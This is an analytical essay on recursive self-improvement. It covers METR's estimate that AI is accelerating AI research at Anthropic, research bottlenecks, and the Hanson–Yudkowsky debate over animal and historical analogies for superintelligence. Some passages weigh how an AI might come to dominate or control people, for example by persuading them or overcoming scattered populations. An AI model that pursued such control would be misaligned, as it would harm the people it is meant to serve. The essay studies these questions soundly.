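Some systems pass the test by rewriting the software around the model, such as its instructions, tools and stored notes, while leaving the model itself unchanged. AIDE² ran on its own for eight days and found seven improvements. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. This resembles a person who gets more done by keeping better notes, so it might count as weak self-improvement by Yudkowsky's definition, but it is strong self-improvement if the notes and tools count as part of the AI.

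AI also helps design hardware. OpenAI reports that AI improved parts of its chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. Better chips help train better models, but they have to be manufactured first.

AI's share of the coding is larger than its share of the research. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. At Google the figure is over 75%, yet only 11.9% of proposed changes to the code went through with little human involvement. In the 2002 paper Yudkowsky described a stage at which the AI does a significant part of the work but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At the next stage, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it. The leading companies seem to be somewhere between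 these two stages.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. The team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, growth in computing power, and staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

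METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

The estimate of the acceleration is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't check much of the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that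 it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Even so, it is the first serious evidence that the loop in step 4 exists and that it was already having a large effect by late 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest rate people sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

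METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This counts against Chollet's expectation that bottlenecks soon cancel any gain. But there are signs that bottlenecks are slowing progress without stopping it. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress needs computing power, data and research work, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first. To double the overall pace of progress, AI must therefore have made the research work far more than twice as fast.

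Suppose a research project takes 30 days, of which researchers spend 15 thinking and writing code and 15 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 16.5 days, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made that work instant, the project would still take 15 days. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by choosing smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected his hypothetical researchers who think a thousand times faster to do, but some ideas can only be properly judged at full scale.

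Checking changes may be an even tighter constraint. 虎嗅网 cites an analysis of self-improving systems in which verifying changes took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost. An AI that could generate improvements at no cost would therefore reduce the total by only about a quarter at the lower figure and about 6% at the higher. The same survey lists research judgement and computing power among the remaining obstacles.

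Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the value of a in the model, which can't be determined from a single doubling of the pace. Nobody knows whether benchmark scores measure ability directly or on a logarithmic scale. If they measure it directly, the pace doubles after a 41% rise in ability when a is 2, but only after a fourfold rise when a is 0.5. If the scale is logarithmic, with every ten points standing for a doubling of ability, a steady rise in the score is already exponential growth in ability, and a must be above 1 if better AI made the pace double.

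A second doubling would be more informative, especially if it came sooner than the first and without faster growth in chips. If it took longer despite much better models, that would be evidence that research was getting harder faster than AI was getting better at it.

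## Whether the claim undercuts its advocates' own analogies

Advocates of the argument for superintelligence set aside much evidence about people, such as our failure to improve our own brains. But they also rely on such evidence when they say that the human brain proves matter can think, that our ancestors surpassed other apes with brains only three or four times as large, and that evolution produced this result without foresight. A sceptic can object that this is inconsistent, because if possible minds are so unlike ours that human limits are no evidence about them, human successes shouldn't be evidence either.

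The objection succeeds against anyone who says that no finding about humans carries over to other minds. Advocates can instead take each human limit separately and name a cause of it that machines lack, without rejecting other evidence about humans.

There is also a good reason to treat successes differently from failures. If a child can reach a shelf, an adult almost certainly can too, but if the child can't, the adult still might. If natural selection could produce general intelligence without planning ahead, engineers who can plan have a good chance of producing it too. Natural selection's failure to produce anything better is much weaker evidence that engineers can't.

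This reasoning fails if engineers are worse than evolution in some way that matters. Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that evolution had probably put considerably more design work into the simpler levels of the brain than a team of programmers could put into an AI. Even where the reasoning works, evolution's success in producing human intelligence suggests only that engineers could match it, not that anyone could go far beyond it.

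### Ants, chimpanzees and a cheetah

People often say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants. This illustrates how little we might matter to it, since a builder who pours concrete over an anthill has nothing against ants. But the comparison assumes a gap that large, so it gives no reason to expect one.

The comparison also suggests that we would understand a superintelligence as little as ants understand us. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejects this, as Aaronson did in rejecting the comparison with dogs. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a lot about minds in general. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of a computer built around a star. We can calculate how much computing it could do, and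 we know that its messages to other stars could not travel faster than light.

Naam is right, but knowing a machine's limits is different from knowing what it will do. Someone who knows the speed of a chess program can estimate how many positions it examines per second without knowing what it will play next.

Yudkowsky's remark that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees makes a narrower point, that greater numbers can't always make up for a lack of ability. They can't if the task is to design a bridge, but they can if it is to win a wrestling match. The task can also change how the animals rank. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, dogs respond to human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, so one dog might beat six chimpanzees at reading people.

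The cheetah example comes from Cegłowski, who used it in a talk published on Idle Words to explain a premise of the argument he was about to attack. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. Motorcycles can, but evolution could produce them only by first producing people. The example shows that the best evolution has produced need not be the best that physics allows, but it doesn't show how much better than ours a mind could be. Cegłowski said that the most intelligent possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that we don't know how to find out.

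Advocates rely on the comparison between chimpanzees and people more than any other. *General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, notes that we share about 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet we are far better at learning an enormous variety of subjects. Advocates infer that a modest change to a mind can make a huge difference to its abilities, and that another such change may be possible.

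### Cats and emus

Cegłowski answered with his own animal examples. He asked how the brilliant but almost completely paralysed physicist Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour for years, but he couldn't talk it into going in if it didn't want to. Cegłowski thought that an AI on a server would be in the same position, because it would have to persuade people to do what it wanted. Einstein could use his arms, but then he would be relying on force instead of intelligence, and the cat might do well against him. Cegłowski's last example was the Australian soldiers who tried to cull emus with machine guns in the 1930s; the emus scattered and the cull failed.

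*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another online post, adds a case that is harder for advocates to dismiss. It points out that people and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, and considers others that live side by side, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards kill and eat them. Leopards have also eaten many people, so greater intelligence doesn't always put an animal in charge.

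The sceptics' examples need the same scrutiny as the advocates'. In the same talk, Cegłowski warned that an AI far more intelligent than us might be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. If AI would be that different from people, the trouble we have with cats is weak evidence that an AI would have similar trouble with us.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the lessons of the past

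In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts they wrote mainly in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past cases, if any, are a guide to AI. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that they differed most over the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

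Hanson based his forecasts on the history of growth. On his account, growth sped up abruptly with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, the next speed-up would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. Even at the monthly rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. So he didn't think past experience ruled out enormous change. But the gains from farming and industry had spread widely because knowledge leaked between groups, and he expected the gains from AI to spread too.

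Hanson also suggested the work of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart as a past attempt at something like self-improvement. Engelbart planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. In "Friendly Teams", Hanson explained that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

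Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". By his definition, Engelbart's tools were weak self-improvement, since they left the team's brains unchanged. He thought people should reason from causes instead of resemblances. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already given the example of a computer chip, which adds numbers because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus.

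In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If minds that think a million times faster than people took over the research, he would expect progress to speed up, but he wouldn't try to say by how much. He wouldn't just extend the old trend, because engineers thinking at human speed had helped produce it.

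In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson called the choice between surfaces and causes a false one. He argued that we understand everything through abstractions, which keep some details and leave out the rest, and that the right details depend on the question. A hammer's colour doesn't help you work out how heavy it will be in a toolkit, but it matters if you want to hang the hammer on a wall as decoration. Hanson trusted the abstractions of growth economics because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them. In "Test Near, Apply Far", he added that new mechanisms are far too easy to invent, and that someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the empty regions of space should first look for some nearby.

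Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas that had been tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to do it. This is a weakness in his method, which is least useful for the kind of event advocates have in mind. But an untested theory might not have done better, because an observer who watched the first apes could have invented many plausible theories about what would happen next, most of them wrong.

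In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that even a theory that fits the past may have been tested very little. Moore's law could be explained by the passage of time, rising investment or the efforts of human researchers. All three explanations can fit the same graph, but they lead to different predictions once the researchers themselves run on faster chips. He also complained that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers made the workers ever cheaper but never faster than people. Hanson answered that simple economic models normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month. If each step of the work depends on the last, a hundred extra researchers can't replace one who thinks a hundred times faster.

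Yudkowsky was right about this, but his own argument from evolution was weaker. He claimed that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns as it enlarged the brain, and his evidence was that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson replied that this evidence was far from enough, and that nobody should trust an untested idea just because it would be convenient.

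The consistency objection also applies here. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that a plateau for evolution wouldn't show that engineers will reach one. By the same reasoning, steady gains for evolution wouldn't show that engineers will get them too. The comparison with the child and the shelf supports his argument only up to the human level, but he wanted to know what happens above it.

Hanson still thinks people should test their abstractions more. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that people don't do this enough. He suggests trying an idea on known examples and checking whether related ideas lead to the same conclusions about the same case.

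*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions both men made during the debate, gives Hanson a slight lead and calls his reliance on tested abstractions a good policy. Yudkowsky had underestimated how much AI would depend on sheer computing power. Several readers disputed the score. Some pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and that AI did not succeed that way.

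Yudkowsky also did badly on this question. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he called it "science by voodoo doll" to build a neural network and expect it to think. He thought nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without mentioning brains, how their method would produce intelligence. Developers have since trained very capable networks without such a full explanation. He was right that a network's resemblance to a brain didn't prove it would work, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of a known mechanism as good evidence that it wouldn't.

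### Looking for the mechanism

A useful way to test any analogy in this debate is to identify the mechanism that produced the result in the original case and check whether it is present in the new one. This is the causal reasoning Yudkowsky asked for, and Hanson could insist on evidence from other cases that the mechanism works as claimed. If nobody knows the mechanism, the analogy may still suggest something worth investigating, but it can't support much confidence.

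Brain size alone doesn't easily explain the gap between chimpanzees and people, because elephants' brains weigh more than three times as much as ours. Vinding thinks the crucial differences are language that can express abstract ideas, and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees, by his account, have better working memory than people, and people had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Someone born 30,000 years ago could presumably have learned physics if there had been anyone to teach it.

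This is good evidence that culture was part of the mechanism, but the brain mattered too. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a baby chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would have raised a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. A human upbringing is therefore not enough to make a chimpanzee like us. Our ancestors had brains that could absorb a culture, and they gradually built up a useful one.

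Trained models already have much of this mechanism, because they learn from the writing human culture has produced. Vinding concludes that the leap can't happen again, because going from no science to some is a step from zero to one, and any later mind can only add to what we have. This is true, but it leaves open how much a later mind could add. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered about 37 metres. Nobody can repeat the step from no powered flight to some, but airliners can now fly more than 15,000 kilometres without landing.

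Vinding's explanation is more damaging to the idea that one machine will suddenly surpass everyone. If people came to dominate chimpanzees through thousands of years of shared discoveries, human history is no precedent for a single brain doing it alone. An advocate could reply that copies of an AI might share discoveries much faster than people do. That may be right, but it depends on facts about computers, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds no support.

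The emu analogy is no better. In 1932 the Australian army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to deal with some 20,000 emus. The birds scattered when the shooting started, and there were too few men to chase them all. By the major's own figures, the soldiers fired ten rounds for every emu they killed. The campaign failed because a small force used the wrong method against targets that spread out and ran.

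An AI could face a similar problem if it tried to control billions of people scattered around the world. But after the soldiers' defeat, local hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties from the authorities in six months of 1934. The episode therefore supports the claim that the more intelligent side can fail at its first attempt, but not the claim that intelligence is no help, because people used theirs to find a better method.

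Cegłowski's analogy of Hawking's cat fails the test sooner. Hawking couldn't persuade his cat because cats don't understand arguments or promises, whereas people do and persuade one another every day. Cegłowski's separate point that an AI without a body has to act through others is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the analogy.

### Proof that something is possible, and estimates of how far it goes

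In 2019 Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in just under two hours, with teams of pacemakers to shield him from the wind. That one run proved that a human being can do it, even though Kipchoge is an extremely unusual person. But it doesn't show whether anyone could ever do it in an hour and a half.

Advocates can use human minds in the first way without any inconsistency. If brains are ordinary matter, one human brain is enough to prove that ordinary matter can support general intelligence. Cegłowski listed this among the premises of the argument, and didn't dispute it. It remains true even if humans are the strangest minds there could be. (It doesn't prove that engineers know how to build such a mind, only that physics allows one.)

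To estimate how far intelligence can go, advocates need to know how ability changes as minds improve, and they can't learn this from the single example of humans. Adding chimpanzees gives two examples, which Yudkowsky himself considered too few to draw a curve through. Suppose, for illustration, that chimpanzees have a brain size of 1 and an ability of 1, and that humans have a brain size of 4 and an ability of 10. Many curves pass through both points, and they give different abilities at a brain size of 16.

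| Assumption about how ability grows | Ability at brain size 16 |
| --- | --- |
| It rises by the same amount for each unit of size | 46 |
| It rises tenfold whenever size rises fourfold | 100 |
| It levels off at a ceiling of 11 | Just under 11 |

All three assumptions fit both animals perfectly. The first two suggest a mind far above ours, and the third suggests that we are almost as good as minds get. Measuring more chimpanzees and people wouldn't help us choose between the assumptions, because every new measurement would fall near one of the two points we already have.

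Chess gives a better idea of the upper limit on performance, because programs have gone well beyond people. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would have an Elo rating of around 3,600, only about 718 points above Magnus Carlsen's record. So the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, which is the opposite of what the comparison with ants suggests. Yet Carlsen at his best could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against a perfect player. Even if the best possible performance in other fields were as close to ours as it is in chess, a machine could still beat us nearly every time.
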